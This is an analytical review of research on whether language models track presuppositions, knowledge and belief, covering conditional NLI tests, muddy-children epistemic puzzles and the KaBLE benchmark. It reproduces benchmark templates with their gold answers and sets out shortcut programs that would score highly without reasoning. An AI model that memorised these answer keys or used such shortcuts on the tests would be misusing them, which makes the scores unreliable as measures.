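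Invented facts are useful because what models remember about real ones affects their answers. With "might" and conditionals, the models did worst when the underlying claim was true, because the text then contained an answer they also remembered. Most did best when the claim was false, but often only because it conflicted with their memory, which led them to answer "None" whether or not the text was hypothetical. Sometimes a model answered from memory instead of the text. One read that the Deutsche Mark "may be" Germany's currency and answered "Euro". Telling the models to ignore what they knew improved their scores but did not remove these effects.

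### Does Theo have a wife?

The right answer is much less clear for some conditional sentences. People who hear "If Theo hates sonnets, so does his wife" conclude that Theo has a wife. Several leading theories predict only a weaker presupposition, that *if* Theo hates sonnets, he has a wife. The gap between this prediction and what people infer is called the proviso problem.

The theories make the weaker prediction to account for sentences such as "If Theo is married, his wife hates sonnets", which does not take for granted that Theo has a wife because the if-clause introduces that assumption. On these theories, a sentence of the form "If A, then B" requires only that B's presupposition holds once A is assumed. This works for the sentence above but gives an oddly weak result for "If Theo hates sonnets, so does his wife". The predicted presupposition is only that Theo has a wife if he hates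 sonnets. In other sentences the weaker reading is natural. "If John is a scuba diver, he'll bring his wetsuit" may take for granted only that John owns a wetsuit if he dives.

Azin, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?*, turned the problem into an NLI test by expanding 900 conditionals containing a possessive or the word "again" into about 8,500 pairs. Each pair had two gold answers, one based on human interpretation and one on theory. The related models RoBERTa and DeBERTa, already trained on MultiNLI, matched the human answer on all 900 original pairs and the theoretical answer on none. But for all 900, the human answer was "entailment" and the theoretical answer was "neutral", so a program that always printed "entailment" would get the same scores.

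A more revealing test changed the trigger phrase. For example, "If Nadia attends the conference, she'll never watch *Star Wars* again" implies that she has watched *Star Wars*, but this conclusion no longer follows if *Titanic* replaces *Star Wars* in the premise only. Without further training, models gave the new right answer for only 24% to 52% of such changes. After training on conditionals from the same source, all four models in the study (RoBERTa, DeBERTa and small versions of Llama and Gemma) scored below 4% on the items with "again". Scores on possessives ranged from 0% for DeBERTa to over 80% for Llama on one group of items.

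Azin and colleagues conclude that the models relied on the position of the trigger phrase, not its meaning. The items with "again" can't fully establish this, because the word stays in place when the film changes, so a model that reacts to "again" would make the same mistake as one that reacts to the structure of the sentence. The result is still evidence that the models don't work out *what* happened before. The researchers also estimated how much each word influenced the answers. The trigger phrase strongly influenced RoBERTa's answers but had little effect on DeBERTa's, even though both scored at least 99% on conditionals with a changed structure, so similar scores can come from different cues.

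The extra training also taught the models a new shortcut. In some training examples, "again" occurred with a related if-clause and the answer was neutral, and the models apparently learned that combination as a rule. When an if-clause about a film festival replaced one about a conference, three of the four models got fewer than 15% of the "again" items right, although the change did not affect the correct answer.

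Azin, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked for ratings instead of labels in *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals*. They wrote 90 conditionals in which the if-clause was relevant, somewhat relevant or irrelevant to the presupposition. Then 120 people and four models rated how likely the presupposition was to be true, from 0 to 7.

| Average rating, no background information | Relevant | Somewhat relevant | Irrelevant |
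|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.83 | 5.93 | 6.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.60 | 6.53 | 6.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.60 | 4.83 | 5.17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.37 | 6.20 | 6.03 |

People gave clearly lower ratings when the if-clause was irrelevant, as in "If Sara likes coffee, she'll bring her wetsuit", but GPT-5's average rating rose. It gave a 6 in both the Sara example and the scuba diver example, and its explanation cited the possessive and general knowledge about who owns what. Azin and colleagues interpret this as reliance on lexical cues.

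GPT-5's answer can be defended, though. According to the account that motivated the experiment, listeners treat a presupposition as conditional on the if-clause when the if-clause makes it much more likely, and otherwise take it as true. Liking coffee doesn't make owning a wetsuit more likely, so a listener should conclude that Sara has one. The instructions also said to assume that the speaker was honest and reliable. People may have given lower ratings because the sentence was strange, or because they were estimating how many coffee drinkers own wetsuits.

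The smaller models, Llama and Qwen, came closest to how people ranked the sentences, but the correlations were weak (0.21 to 0.38). When the items included some background information, these models' written reasoning met only about 40% of a checklist drawn from theories of presupposition, compared with just over 60% for GPT-5 and Gemini. The paper cautions that the checklist may reward articulate explanations more than good reasoning, and that people may not reason the way the theories describe.

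### Whose theory supplies the answer?

The proviso problem is an extreme case because the two gold answers conflict on most items. But linguists also disagree on whether presuppositions belong to the meaning of a sentence or arise from how speakers use it. Even experts may not recognise the same presuppositions in ordinary text. When Jeretič and colleagues had three experts examine 200 MultiNLI pairs, at least one expert found a presupposition in 51, but two or more agreed on only 8.

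Templates avoid much of this disagreement by using clear cases. But the sentences can be strange, such as "Sabrina only reveals this pasta", and a model can easily learn the patterns. Jeretič and colleagues therefore intended their data only for testing, and Basmov and colleagues gave their models no solved examples. The correct answers are well established for a test of "Ann realized that" and "Ann hopes that" in plain affirmative sentences. With conditionals, a low score may mean only that the model's answers fit a different theory.

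### Puzzles about who knows what

Epistemic logic, the formal logic of knowledge, gives answers that don't depend on how people use "know" in conversation. It treats a person as knowing a claim if the claim is true in every situation they can't rule out. Dynamic epistemic logic adds rules for eliminating situations when someone makes an announcement.

The standard example is the muddy children puzzle. In a version from *Grounded Continuation* (2026), Alice and Bob have mud on their foreheads and Carol does not. Each child sees the others' foreheads but not their own. Their father says that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether they know if they are muddy themselves.

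| What happens | Situations left | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has spoken | 8 | nothing |
| The father says at least one child is muddy | 7 | all three are clean |
| All three children say they don't know | 4 | only one child is muddy |
| Alice and Bob say they know, Carol says she doesn't | 1 | everything except Alice and Bob muddy, Carol clean |

The main step is in the third row. If only one child were muddy, that child would have seen two clean faces and realized immediately who was muddy. Since nobody knew, at least two children are muddy. Alice sees mud on Bob and none on Carol, so she must be the other muddy child. Bob reasons the same way about himself. Once they have spoken, Carol can work out that she is clean.

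Sileo and Lernould (2023), in *MindGames*, generated many puzzles of this type and used a logic program to calculate the answers. In some, the children have mud on their foreheads, and in others a mirror lets them see themselves too. Other puzzles involve thirst, which only the thirsty person can detect, or cards that some players have seen. A model has to decide whether a statement such as "Alice can know whether Bob is muddy" is true. Every puzzle contains "know", and half the statements are true, so a model can't get the answer from that word alone.

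Two researchers averaged 94% on a sample, and most of their errors came from confusing "know whether" with "know that". Larger GPT-3 models did not clearly outperform smaller ones. GPT-4 solved 14 of 20 puzzles in an informal trial. In one puzzle it got wrong, an announcement stated that not everyone's forehead was muddy, but GPT-4 denied that Robert could know whether everyone's forehead was muddy.

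Sileo and Lernould looked for shortcuts by training a small model on 11,200 puzzles. The model scored 83% on new puzzles, and they assumed that the ones it answered confidently contained cues that gave away the answer. The model could also have learned some of the logic, but its score shows how much a model can gain from practice on the templates.

*History of the Muddy Children Puzzle* (2026) gives the general solution to the classic puzzle. If *m* children are muddy, they all realise it in round *m*. If the father says that at least *q* children are muddy, rather than at least one, they realise it in round *m* − *q* + 1. The clean children work out their own state one round later. Anyone who knows this formula can solve the puzzle by counting muddy faces and rounds, without considering what any child knows.

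Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026), in *Beyond Memorization*, designed puzzles to make the formula fail. They made the model one of ten participants and asked about its own state in the first round when it could work out the answer. Some puzzles used familiar stories, such as the muddy children, and others used new stories about gymnasts or patients. In the standard puzzles, everyone saw everyone else. In the irregular ones, a random table determined who saw whom, and a solver had to eliminate situations one by one. The results table gives F1 averaged over "yes" and "no" answers, where 1 is a perfect score.

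| Model | Familiar story, standard | New story, standard | Familiar story, irregular | New story, irregular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

Changing the story made almost no difference in the standard puzzles, so the models had not just memorised the text about muddy children. Scores changed a lot in the irregular puzzles, where random tables determined who could see whom. These tables let some of the other participants see their own state, for example, which never happens in the classic puzzle. Gabay and colleagues conclude that the models recognised a familiar structure and applied its known solution. GPT-5's lower score on familiar stories in the irregular puzzles is consistent with this.

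But the irregular puzzles are also harder. All of them had ten participants, at least eight of them muddy (or the equivalent), and could be answered only in the third round. That leaves 56 possible situations at the start, and a solver has to work out what each of the ten participants would know in each one, then repeat this after the first round's answers. A model that eliminates situations but makes occasional mistakes would also do badly. Irregular puzzles with three participants would help to show whether models are making such mistakes or relying on the formula.

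The prompt may also have lowered some scores, because it told models to answer first and explain afterwards. Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 46% on the standard muddy children puzzle, about what guessing between "yes" and "no" would give, and it may have had no opportunity to reason before answering. More capable models have since replaced all the models tested, so the scores don't measure what the best systems can do now.

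Even a perfect score would reflect only part of what reasoning about belief and knowledge requires. The logic assumes that everyone draws every available conclusion, which is why Sileo and Lernould wrote "can know" instead of "knows". The announcements are always true and everyone hears them, so no participant holds a false belief.

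## The KaBLE question battery

Half the questions in KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Language Evaluation) concern false claims, and many of these ask whether someone believes one. The 2024 preprint by Suzgun and colleagues gives results for 15 language models, and their journal article, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025, covers 24. The project's online leaderboard describes a study of 24 models but repeats averages from the first 15, so readers can easily confuse the two sets of averages.

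### Thirteen questions about each sentence

The researchers began with 500 true sentences on ten subjects, including history, mathematics and medicine. They took the facts from sources such as Britannica and NASA, according to Dolan (2025), in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*. They then wrote a false version of each sentence by changing a detail, and put all 1,000 sentences into 13 templates, which gave 13,000 questions. A model answers each one with "yes", "no" or "undeterminable".

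The table shows the templates and the answers that count as correct, with *p* standing for the sentence. Four tasks repeat others with James and Mary swapped.

| Statement | Question | Tasks | If *p* is true | If *p* is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | Is it true that *p*? | 1 | yes | no, undeterminable |
| *p* | Is it true that *p*? | 1 | yes | no score |
| I know that *p* | Is it true that *p*? | 1 | yes | no score |
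| I believe that *p* | Is it true that *p*? | 1 | yes | no, undeterminable |
| I believe that *p* | Do I believe that *p*? | 1 | yes | yes |
| I believe that *p* | Do I really believe that *p*? | 1 | yes, undeterminable | yes, undeterminable |
| James believes that *p* | Does James believe that *p*? | 2 | yes | yes |
| James believes that *p*, Mary does not | Does James believe that *p*? | 2 | yes | yes |
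| James knows that Mary knows that *p* | Is it true that *p*? | 1 | yes | no score |
| James knows that Mary knows that *p* | Does Mary know that *p*? | 1 | yes | no score |
| James knows that Mary knows that *p* | Does James know that *p*? | 1 | yes, undeterminable | no score |

Each false sentence differs from a true one only in a detail, so subject matter can't explain why a model does worse on the false half. Familiarity might explain some of the difference, since a model has probably read the true version many times and the false one rarely or never.

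Suzgun and colleagues set no correct answer when *p* is false and the statement asserts it or says that someone knows it. A model could then either take the speaker's word or reject the claim. That leaves 21 scored combinations of task and truth value, each with 500 questions.

### Scores on first-person and third-person beliefs

In one example, a user says they believe that cracking their knuckles will give them arthritis, then asks the model whether they believe it. On questions of this form, the 15 models in the preprint averaged 92.1% accuracy when the belief was true and 54.4% when it was false. GPT-4o scored 98.2% and 64.4%. When the false belief belonged to James or Mary instead of the user, the 15 models averaged 80.7%.

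The journal article compares models released before GPT-4o with GPT-4o and later models. The figures below come from Nature Asia's press release, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025).

| | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in verifying true claims | 84.8% | 91.1% |
| Accuracy in verifying false claims | 71.5% | 91.5% |
| Factual-false gap, "I believe" | 38.6 | 34.3 |
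| Factual-false gap, "Mary believes" | 15.5 | 1.6 |

The press release says that newer models were "34.3% less likely" to acknowledge a false first-person belief than a true one. This probably means percentage points, but a relative decrease would give a similar result. Dolan gives these models' average on false first-person beliefs as 62.6%, so their average on true ones would be about 97% if the 34.3 is a difference in points, or about 95% if it is a relative decrease.

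The newer models were much better at recognising false claims and had almost no gap left for third-person beliefs. But their first-person gap was only about four points smaller. Better factual knowledge may even make a model do worse on the first-person questions, because a model that doesn't recognise a claim as false won't correct it.

The failure varied widely between models. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B confirmed 94.2% of false first-person beliefs. DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before it answers, confirmed only 14.4%, although it scored over 90% on true ones. The average for newer models therefore describes neither of them well.

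Comparing the "I" and "James" questions helps narrow down the cause. Both have the same verb and the same false claim, so a rule about the word "believe", or a general inability to understand that people can be wrong, would affect both equally. Newer models confirmed about 95% of false third-person beliefs, so neither can be their main problem, and something about the user being the believer changes their answers.

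The 95% score is weaker evidence that the models keep track of what James thinks. The question repeats the statement almost word for word, so a program that only checks whether the two match would score 100%. Adding Mary, who doesn't believe the claim, wouldn't change the program's score, because the question is always about the person who believes it.

Adding "really" to the question, as in "Do I really believe that *p*?", also lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on false claims from 94.2% to 63.6%. Both "yes" and "undeterminable" count as correct on this task, so the model answered "no" to more than a third of these questions. Dolan suggests that models may be relying on "superficial pattern matching". But people often use "really" to express doubt, so a listener might reasonably hear the reworded question as an invitation to reconsider.

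### Do models lean on "know"?

Suzgun and colleagues also conclude that models rely too much on linguistic cues when they verify facts, because the 15 models did better with true claims when the user said "I know that *p*" than when the question came with no statement. But two other tasks use the same question, and judging the effect of "know" requires the averages from all four.

| Before "Is it true that *p*?" | Accuracy when *p* is true |
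|---|---|
| I know that *p* | 92.1% |
| *p* | 91.2% |
| nothing | 85.7% |
| I believe that *p* | 83.7% |

Compared with no statement, saying "I know that *p*" raised accuracy by 6.4 percentage points, and simply asserting *p* raised it by 5.5. The words "I know that" therefore added only 0.9 points, or four to five more right answers in 500 questions. The bare assertion might help because a model takes it as evidence, or just because the model is more inclined to agree with something the user has already said.

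"I believe that" had a larger effect, with accuracy 7.5 points lower than after a bare assertion. The drop could show that models understand the verb, since someone who says "I believe" is usually less sure than someone who states a claim outright. Some of the drop may also come from the scoring. A reader who goes only by the statement should answer "undeterminable", as with Ann's belief about the bridge, but that answer counts as wrong when *p* is true because the scoring relies on the model using what it already knows about *p*.

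These averages cover only true claims, where a rule like "know, therefore yes" can't cause errors. False claims are a better test of the rule. GPT-4o rejected 83.6% of them when asked directly and 72.4% after "I know that *p*", so the statement changed its verdict on about 56 of the 500 false claims. The cause could again be the assertion rather than the verb, and only GPT-4o's score after a bare false assertion could separate the two. Either way, GPT-4o did not follow the rule strictly, because it would then have rejected none of the claims after "I know".

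The researchers also state that models lack a robust understanding that knowledge requires truth. The accuracy figures can't establish this, because the questions about knowing something false have no score, and when *p* is true, a model can answer from memory without thinking about what "know" means. The evidence therefore has to come from what the models wrote. Dolan reports that when a user claimed to know something false, the models seldom pointed out the contradiction and instead checked the claim or rejected it. But rejecting the claim is correct, just as it is correct to reject the report that Ann knows London is the capital of France.

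The written answers to the questions about James and Mary are more informative. Even when a model correctly concluded that *p* was true, it sometimes argued that knowledge implies truth and at other times dismissed what James and Mary knew as irrelevant. Both arguments can be sound for a familiar fact, but a model that switches between them isn't applying a single understanding of "know".

### What simple programs would score

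"Yes" is an acceptable answer in 19 of the 21 scored combinations, so a program that always prints "yes" would get 9,500 of the 10,500 scored questions right, or about 90%. It would fail only in the other two combinations, where *p* is false and the question is "Is it true that *p*?", asked either on its own or after "I believe that *p*".

The same calculation works for other simple programs:

| Program | True claims | False claims | All scored questions |
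|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 100% | 75% | 90% |
| Always "no" | 0% | 25% | 10% |
| Always "undeterminable" | 15% | 38% | 24% |
| Picks an answer at random | 38% | 46% | 41% |
| "Yes" if the text contains "know", otherwise "undeterminable" | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| Looks up *p* and says whether it is true, whatever the question | 100% | 25% | 71% |
| Looks up *p* if the question is "Is it true that *p*?", otherwise "yes" | 100% | 100% | 100% |

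The program that looks for "know" is a version of the two-line program that solved the bridge items. On KaBLE, it scores slightly below random guessing, so a model can't get a high total by following that rule alone.

The last program gets a perfect score without reading the statement, using only a store of facts and the form of the question. A perfect score therefore would not show that a model had worked out who believes what. It would help to ask about Mary in the items where only James believes the claim, because the right answer would then be "no".

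The program that looks up every claim is the most useful comparison for interpreting the failures. On "Do I believe that *p*?", it would score 100% for true claims and 0% for false ones. DeepSeek R1 comes close to that pattern, with scores of over 90% and 14.4%, while Llama 3.3 70B's high score on false beliefs is closer to what the "yes" program would get. Low confirmation scores are therefore more informative than high ones, because a model that always agreed, or simply matched the question to the statement, would score high.

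A habit of saying "yes" is a realistic concern. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, found a bias towards "yes" in all three models they tested on judgements about language. GPT-3.5 shows a similar tendency on KaBLE, where it identified true claims nearly 90% of the time but false ones less than half the time. Since both "no" and "undeterminable" count as correct for a false claim, the model must have said "yes" to more than half of the false claims, compared with a third for random guessing.

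Another test of reasoning about other minds had a similar weakness. In a faux pas test, a character says something hurtful without knowing the facts that make it hurtful, and the question is whether the character knew. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* points out that the right answer was always "no", which could explain why Llama 2 70B scored perfectly. The researchers then wrote new stories in three versions, where the remark suggested that the speaker didn't know, that they did, or neither, so a model that gives the same answer to all three can no longer pass.

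### When "undeterminable" counts

A model's score on a task can depend entirely on whether "undeterminable" counts as correct. In one task, the model must say whether James knows that *p*, given that James knows that Mary knows that *p*. When *p* was true, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0% if only "yes" counted and 100% if "undeterminable" counted too, so it must have answered "undeterminable" every time.

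There are arguments for both rules. James can infer *p* in one short step from the fact that Mary knows it, and epistemic logic assumes that he does. But the statement leaves open whether he has drawn that conclusion. Claude's answers could reflect that distinction, or it may just have been cautious with any sentence that uses "know" twice. Under either rule, the score doesn't show which explanation is right.

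The extra accepted answer also makes it harder to compare results on true and false claims. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 verified 98.2% of false claims correctly and 94.4% of true ones. Dolan calls this counterintuitive and suggests that efforts to prevent made-up answers may have overcorrected. A simpler explanation is that "undeterminable" is marked wrong for a true claim but right for a false one. Random guessing would get 33% of the true claims right and 67% of the false ones.

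### Why models correct the user

Suzgun and colleagues attribute the first-person failures mainly to a tendency to correct people. James Zou, the study's senior author, says in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* that current systems lack "a complete or consistent mental model of the human user". In his example, a user who believes that humans use only 10% of their brains asks ChatGPT what percentage the user believes it is. ChatGPT explains that the 10% figure is a myth instead of answering "10%". A tutor who responded this way would never find out what a student had misunderstood.

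Outside experts interviewed in Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT* mostly agreed the problem was serious but described it differently. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, of Toulouse Business School, called it a "premature fact check" and said a system should first register what the speaker believes and then, if appropriate, verify it. Josep Curto, of the Open University of Catalonia, similarly said models put their factual knowledge ahead of the user's beliefs. Pablo Haya Coll, of the Autonomous University of Madrid, saw a structural weakness in distinguishing "subjective conviction and objective truth".

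The third-person results support Carrasco-Farré and Curto more than Haya Coll, at least for newer models. A model that could not separate conviction from truth should also have trouble with Mary's false beliefs. Haya Coll also mentioned training models to be more cautious as a possible remedy for made-up answers. Such training might lower scores on KaBLE's confirmation questions, because "undeterminable" counts as wrong when a user has just said what they believe.

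The correction can also be wrong. Suzgun and colleagues note that models sometimes rely on outdated knowledge when a statement concerns something new. A model that checks every belief against its memory may then correct a user who is right.

When asked only whether the user held a false belief, the models tended to correct the belief. A summary by the science news service Scimex, *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion*, reverses this finding, saying that all the models "systematically failed to correct the false belief". The press release printed below the summary describes the result accurately.

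### Could the question be a request for correction?

The models' answers may be more reasonable than these reactions suggest. People rarely say they believe something and then ask whether they believe it, because they already know. A listener who assumes that the question has a purpose may hear "Do I believe that *p*?" as "Am I right about *p*?" Answering "no" would then be helpful if *p* is false. Nguyen and Salim come close to this view when they attribute the errors to task confusion, but they describe the confusion as a mistake rather than a reasonable interpretation of the question.

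This would also explain why it matters who holds the belief. Someone who says "I believe that the side gate is closed" is usually making a claim about the gate as well as about themselves, so if the gate is open, the listener has a reason to mention it. "James believes that the side gate is closed" doesn't commit the speaker to anything about the gate, so there is nobody in the conversation to correct.

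Some evidence suggests that recent models are sensitive to what a speaker is committed to. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on sentences like "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that". Such a sentence could be true, yet it is absurd to assert, because people who assert something present themselves as believing it. The philosopher G. E. Moore described this puzzle in 1942. The absurdity disappears if the speaker is a pupil who reads the first half from a worksheet and then adds a comment.

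The worksheet story made the models much more likely to say that the sentence made sense, by 53 percentage points when they reasoned before answering and by 40 when they did not. For an ordinary sentence, the increases were only 6 and 15 points. The story also had little effect on "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", which the pupil wasn't reading from the worksheet. The models were therefore responding to whether the speaker was asserting the claim, not just to the words.

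The models may not have been reasoning about the speaker's mind. Zheng and colleagues found that the models' interpretations of what a speaker might believe did not match how they would choose what to say themselves. In their written reasoning, the Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned Moore by name more than 89% of the time. The researchers conclude that the models mostly applied a remembered rule about such sentences. A model could likewise have learned to correct users who say "I believe" without considering what each user wants.

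The excuse has limits. KaBLE's questions have three answer options, like a school exam, and a person taking an exam would probably answer the literal question. If the question were ambiguous, a good assistant could say that the user does believe the claim and add that it is false, but the options don't allow that. The excuse also fits Zou's example of the 10% myth less well, because that question asks for the number the user has in mind, and an explanation of the facts doesn't answer it.

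### Missing human scores and newer models

KaBLE appears to have no human baseline, which would help settle whether the question is misleading. The gold answer would be doubtful if people also answered "no" to some of the false first-person beliefs, but the models' errors would be harder to attribute to the question if nearly everyone answered "yes". Human answers would be especially useful for "Do I really believe that *p*?", where the researchers had to decide which responses were reasonable.

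No KaBLE results appear to have been published for the leading closed models of 2026. Nguyen and Salim reran the first-person confirmation task on ten models with public weights, including the Qwen 3.5 series from 2026, and varied the expression of belief in 18 ways. They caution that closed frontier models may behave differently. Zheng and colleagues tested newer models on first-person belief sentences, but asked whether the sentences made sense rather than whether the speaker held a belief.

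Progress on another test suggests that KaBLE's older scores may be a poor guide to current systems. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reports scores on a belief-tracking test, using a strict measure that requires correct answers to several variants of a question. GPT-4 had the best model score in 2023, at 12.3. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4, and the human reference score was 87.5. But a model could improve on that test and still correct users on KaBLE. Improvement was uneven even within KaBLE. Models released after GPT-4o nearly eliminated the third-person gap, but most of the first-person gap remained.

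## Experiments that change the wording and keep the claim

KaBLE expresses beliefs with only the verb "believe", so its scores can't show how much the models' errors depend on that word. To find out, researchers change the words that express the belief and keep the claim and the type of question the same. For example, "I suppose that the bridge is closed" and "I am certain that the bridge is closed" contain the same claim. If a model's answer changes between them, the claim's difficulty and familiarity can't explain the change. The wording must be the cause, provided the model always gives the same answer to the same text.

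If a rewording keeps the meaning of a sentence, a model's answer should stay the same. Zheng and colleagues tested this with sentences that are absurd to assert, such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that". They reworded each sentence in five ways, for example by ending it with "but I don't think it is" or by mentioning another gate in the middle. None of the model families accepted the new versions more often than the original, so the models were not just rejecting memorised wording.

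Wordings with different meanings can also have the same correct answer. Someone who supposes something is less sure than someone who is certain of it, but if either of them states their attitude and then asks whether they hold it, the correct answer is "yes".

### Eighteen ways to state a belief

Nguyen and Salim replaced "believe" with 17 other expressions in KaBLE's question about the user's own belief. A typical item was "I suppose that X. Do I suppose that X?" Ten models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 families answered all 18,000 questions, 1,000 for each expression. The table gives their average accuracy for four of the expressions.

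| Expression | X is true | X is false | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| I vaguely remember | 83.2% | 33.4% | +49.8 |
| I believe | 89.2% | 61.7% | +27.5 |
| I am 80% confident | 79.0% | 57.0% | +22.0 |
| I seriously doubt | 54.4% | 69.1% | −14.7 |

Averaged across models, the gap for "I am certain" was 49 points, almost as large as the gap for "I vaguely remember". The gap varied widely between models. For "believe", it was 3 points for Gemma 3 27B and 61 points for Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B. Listing "yes" as the second or third option instead of the first did not remove the gap for any model.

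Six of the expressions stated a percentage, from "I am 0% confident" to "I am 100% confident". The five largest models scored at least 73% on both true and false claims at every level up to 80%. At 100%, their accuracy fell by 18 to 48 points on false claims and by less than 5 points on true ones. The smaller models already had trouble at "80% confident". The average across all ten models on false claims at that level was 57%, so the five smaller ones averaged at most 41%.

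The grammar of the questions complicates some comparisons. The appendix prints a single template, in which the same words follow "I" and "Do I". Filled in literally, it gives "Do I am certain that X?", "Do I was told that X?" and "Do I don't believe that X?". Twelve of the 18 expressions produce an ungrammatical question, so part of the difference between "am certain" and "believe" could come from the grammar. Bad grammar can't explain the overall pattern, because "vaguely remember", "believe" and "seriously doubt" all fit the template and still have very different gaps. It also can't explain the drop at "100% confident", since all six confidence levels break the template in the same way.

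"Vaguely remember" is also a problem because "remember" is factive, meaning that "I remember that X" implies X is true. If X is false, a careful listener could say that the user only seems to remember it, so "no" is a defensible answer. The largest gap in the study is therefore for an expression whose gold answer is open to dispute.

### What the reversed gap implies

If task confusion only meant answering whether X is true, it couldn't explain the results for "seriously doubt". The table shows how a model would answer if it interpreted the prompt as each of three questions, and how often the ten models actually said "yes".

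| Question in mind | Believe, X true | Believe, X false | Doubt, X true | Doubt, X false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the user have this attitude? | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Is X true? | yes | no | yes | no |
| Is the user's attitude correct? | yes | no | no | yes |
| Models' actual "yes" answers | 89% | 62% | 54% | 69% |

A model that only checked whether X is true would ignore the verb. It would still fail on false claims after "I seriously doubt", so its accuracy would stay higher on true claims. A model that judged whether the doubt was justified would say "no" to a user who doubts a true claim and "yes" to one who doubts a false claim, which produces the reversal, with higher accuracy on false claims.

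The size of the reversal gives a rough lower limit on how often this happened. Suppose every answer either responds to one of the three questions in the table or follows a habit that ignores whether X is true, such as always saying "yes". After "doubt", answers to the literal question and habits contribute equally to the scores on true and false claims. Truth checks raise only the score on true claims, and judgements of the attitude raise only the score on false ones. The 14.7-point difference is then the share of attitude judgements minus the share of truth checks, so on average at least 14.7% of the answers to the "doubt" questions must have been judgements of the attitude.

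These answers fit the suggestion that models interpret "Do I believe that *p*?" as "Am I right about *p*?" They also show that the models used the verb, because ignoring it would not reverse the gap. But a model could produce the same results with little understanding, by following a rule that pairs "believe" with true claims and "doubt" with false ones.

The gap also shrank or reversed after "don't believe", "don't think" and "don't suppose", but these results are harder to interpret. Answering "no" to a negative question can mean "No, you don't", which agrees with the user's statement, but the scoring still counts it as wrong.

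### What the models wrote

Nguyen and Salim also had another language model sort 9,000 of the written explanations by strategy. On a separate sample of 200, its labels matched the researchers' 82.5% of the time. In 42.9% of the explanations, the tested model mainly checked whether the claim was true. When the claim was false, these explanations led to the right answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the rest.

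The confusion is explicit in some explanations. Given "I suppose that" followed by a false sentence about the First Crusade, Gemma 3 12B wrote that "the question asks if the statement within it is true", then corrected the name of the pope and answered "no".

A model can make the same mistake and still get the right answer. Llama 3.1 8B also wrote that it had to decide whether a statement was true, but it said "yes" to the false claim because the statement was "already given as true". Its explanation was classified as repetition, not fact-checking, so the 75.8% may include other models that misread the question but still answered correctly.

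The difference between 25.1% and 75.8% doesn't prove that fact-checking caused the errors. As Nguyen and Salim point out, something in the prompt could lead a model both to check the facts and to answer wrongly. The phrase "the most accurate option" in the standard prompt might do this, because it makes the question sound like part of a factual quiz.

### An instruction not to check facts

Nguyen and Salim tested whether fact-checking was the cause by adding one of three instructions to the prompt. One told the models to check the facts before answering, one said that they might or might not do so, and one said that fact-checking was not their job. The table shows average accuracy on false claims. The top row combines "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain".

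| Expression | No instruction | Must check | May check | Must not check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four positive belief expressions | 48.3% | 37.2% | 56.8% | 80.7% |
| I vaguely remember | 33.4% | 25.0% | 39.3% | 62.0% |
| I am 80% confident | 57.0% | 36.0% | 59.1% | 81.5% |
| I seriously doubt | 69.1% | 61.2% | 72.0% | 80.6% |

Forbidding fact-checking also raised accuracy on true claims after "I seriously doubt", from 54.4% to 78.1%, which nearly closed the reversed gap. An earlier version of the study, *Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?*, tested nine models and reported a similar rise on false claims, from 51% to 88%.

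Nguyen and Salim conclude that the models can confirm beliefs but that task confusion interferes. The results under "must check" support this conclusion. A person could check a claim, find it false and still confirm that the user believes it. The models did worse when they had to check first, so checking apparently interfered with their answers.

The phrase "the user's stated belief" can't by itself explain why accuracy on the positive belief expressions rose 32.4 points under the "must not check" instruction. The phrase could give the answer away, because it identifies what the question is about, which the models had got wrong. But all three instructions contain it, and accuracy rose only 8.5 points under "may check" and fell 11.1 points under "must check".

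A more serious problem is that "yes" was always the right answer. A model told not to consider whether the claim is true has little reason to say anything else. An instruction that just made models more agreeable would produce the same scores. Nguyen and Salim acknowledge that they did not test questions like "I believe X. Do I not believe X?", where "yes" would be wrong.

The experiment shows that most of the failures don't come from an inability to accept that a user can believe something false. The models could also pass by matching the question to the statement, so the experiment doesn't show that they work out what the user believes. Nguyen and Salim also measured attention inside the models, which gives separate evidence on the role of fact-checking.

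### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. A person who can add may still get a sum wrong when tired or distracted. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) traces the distinction to work from the 1960s, including Noam Chomsky's, and describes a debate about whether it applies to AI models. The linguist Roni Katzir argues that language models' behaviour directly reflects their competence, so "when they fail it is their competence that is at fault". It isn't obvious that a model has anything comparable to tiredness, which is separate from a person's knowledge of arithmetic.

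One reply is that a test can demand more than the ability it is meant to measure. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) tested the same abilities in more and less demanding ways, including reasoning by analogy and judging whether sentences are grammatical. Models scored lower on the more demanding versions, and the difference was largest for models with fewer parameters and less training data. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) adds that a task that is trivial for people may not be for a model. Confirming a belief that a user has just stated could be such a task, since the model has to work out why the user is asking.

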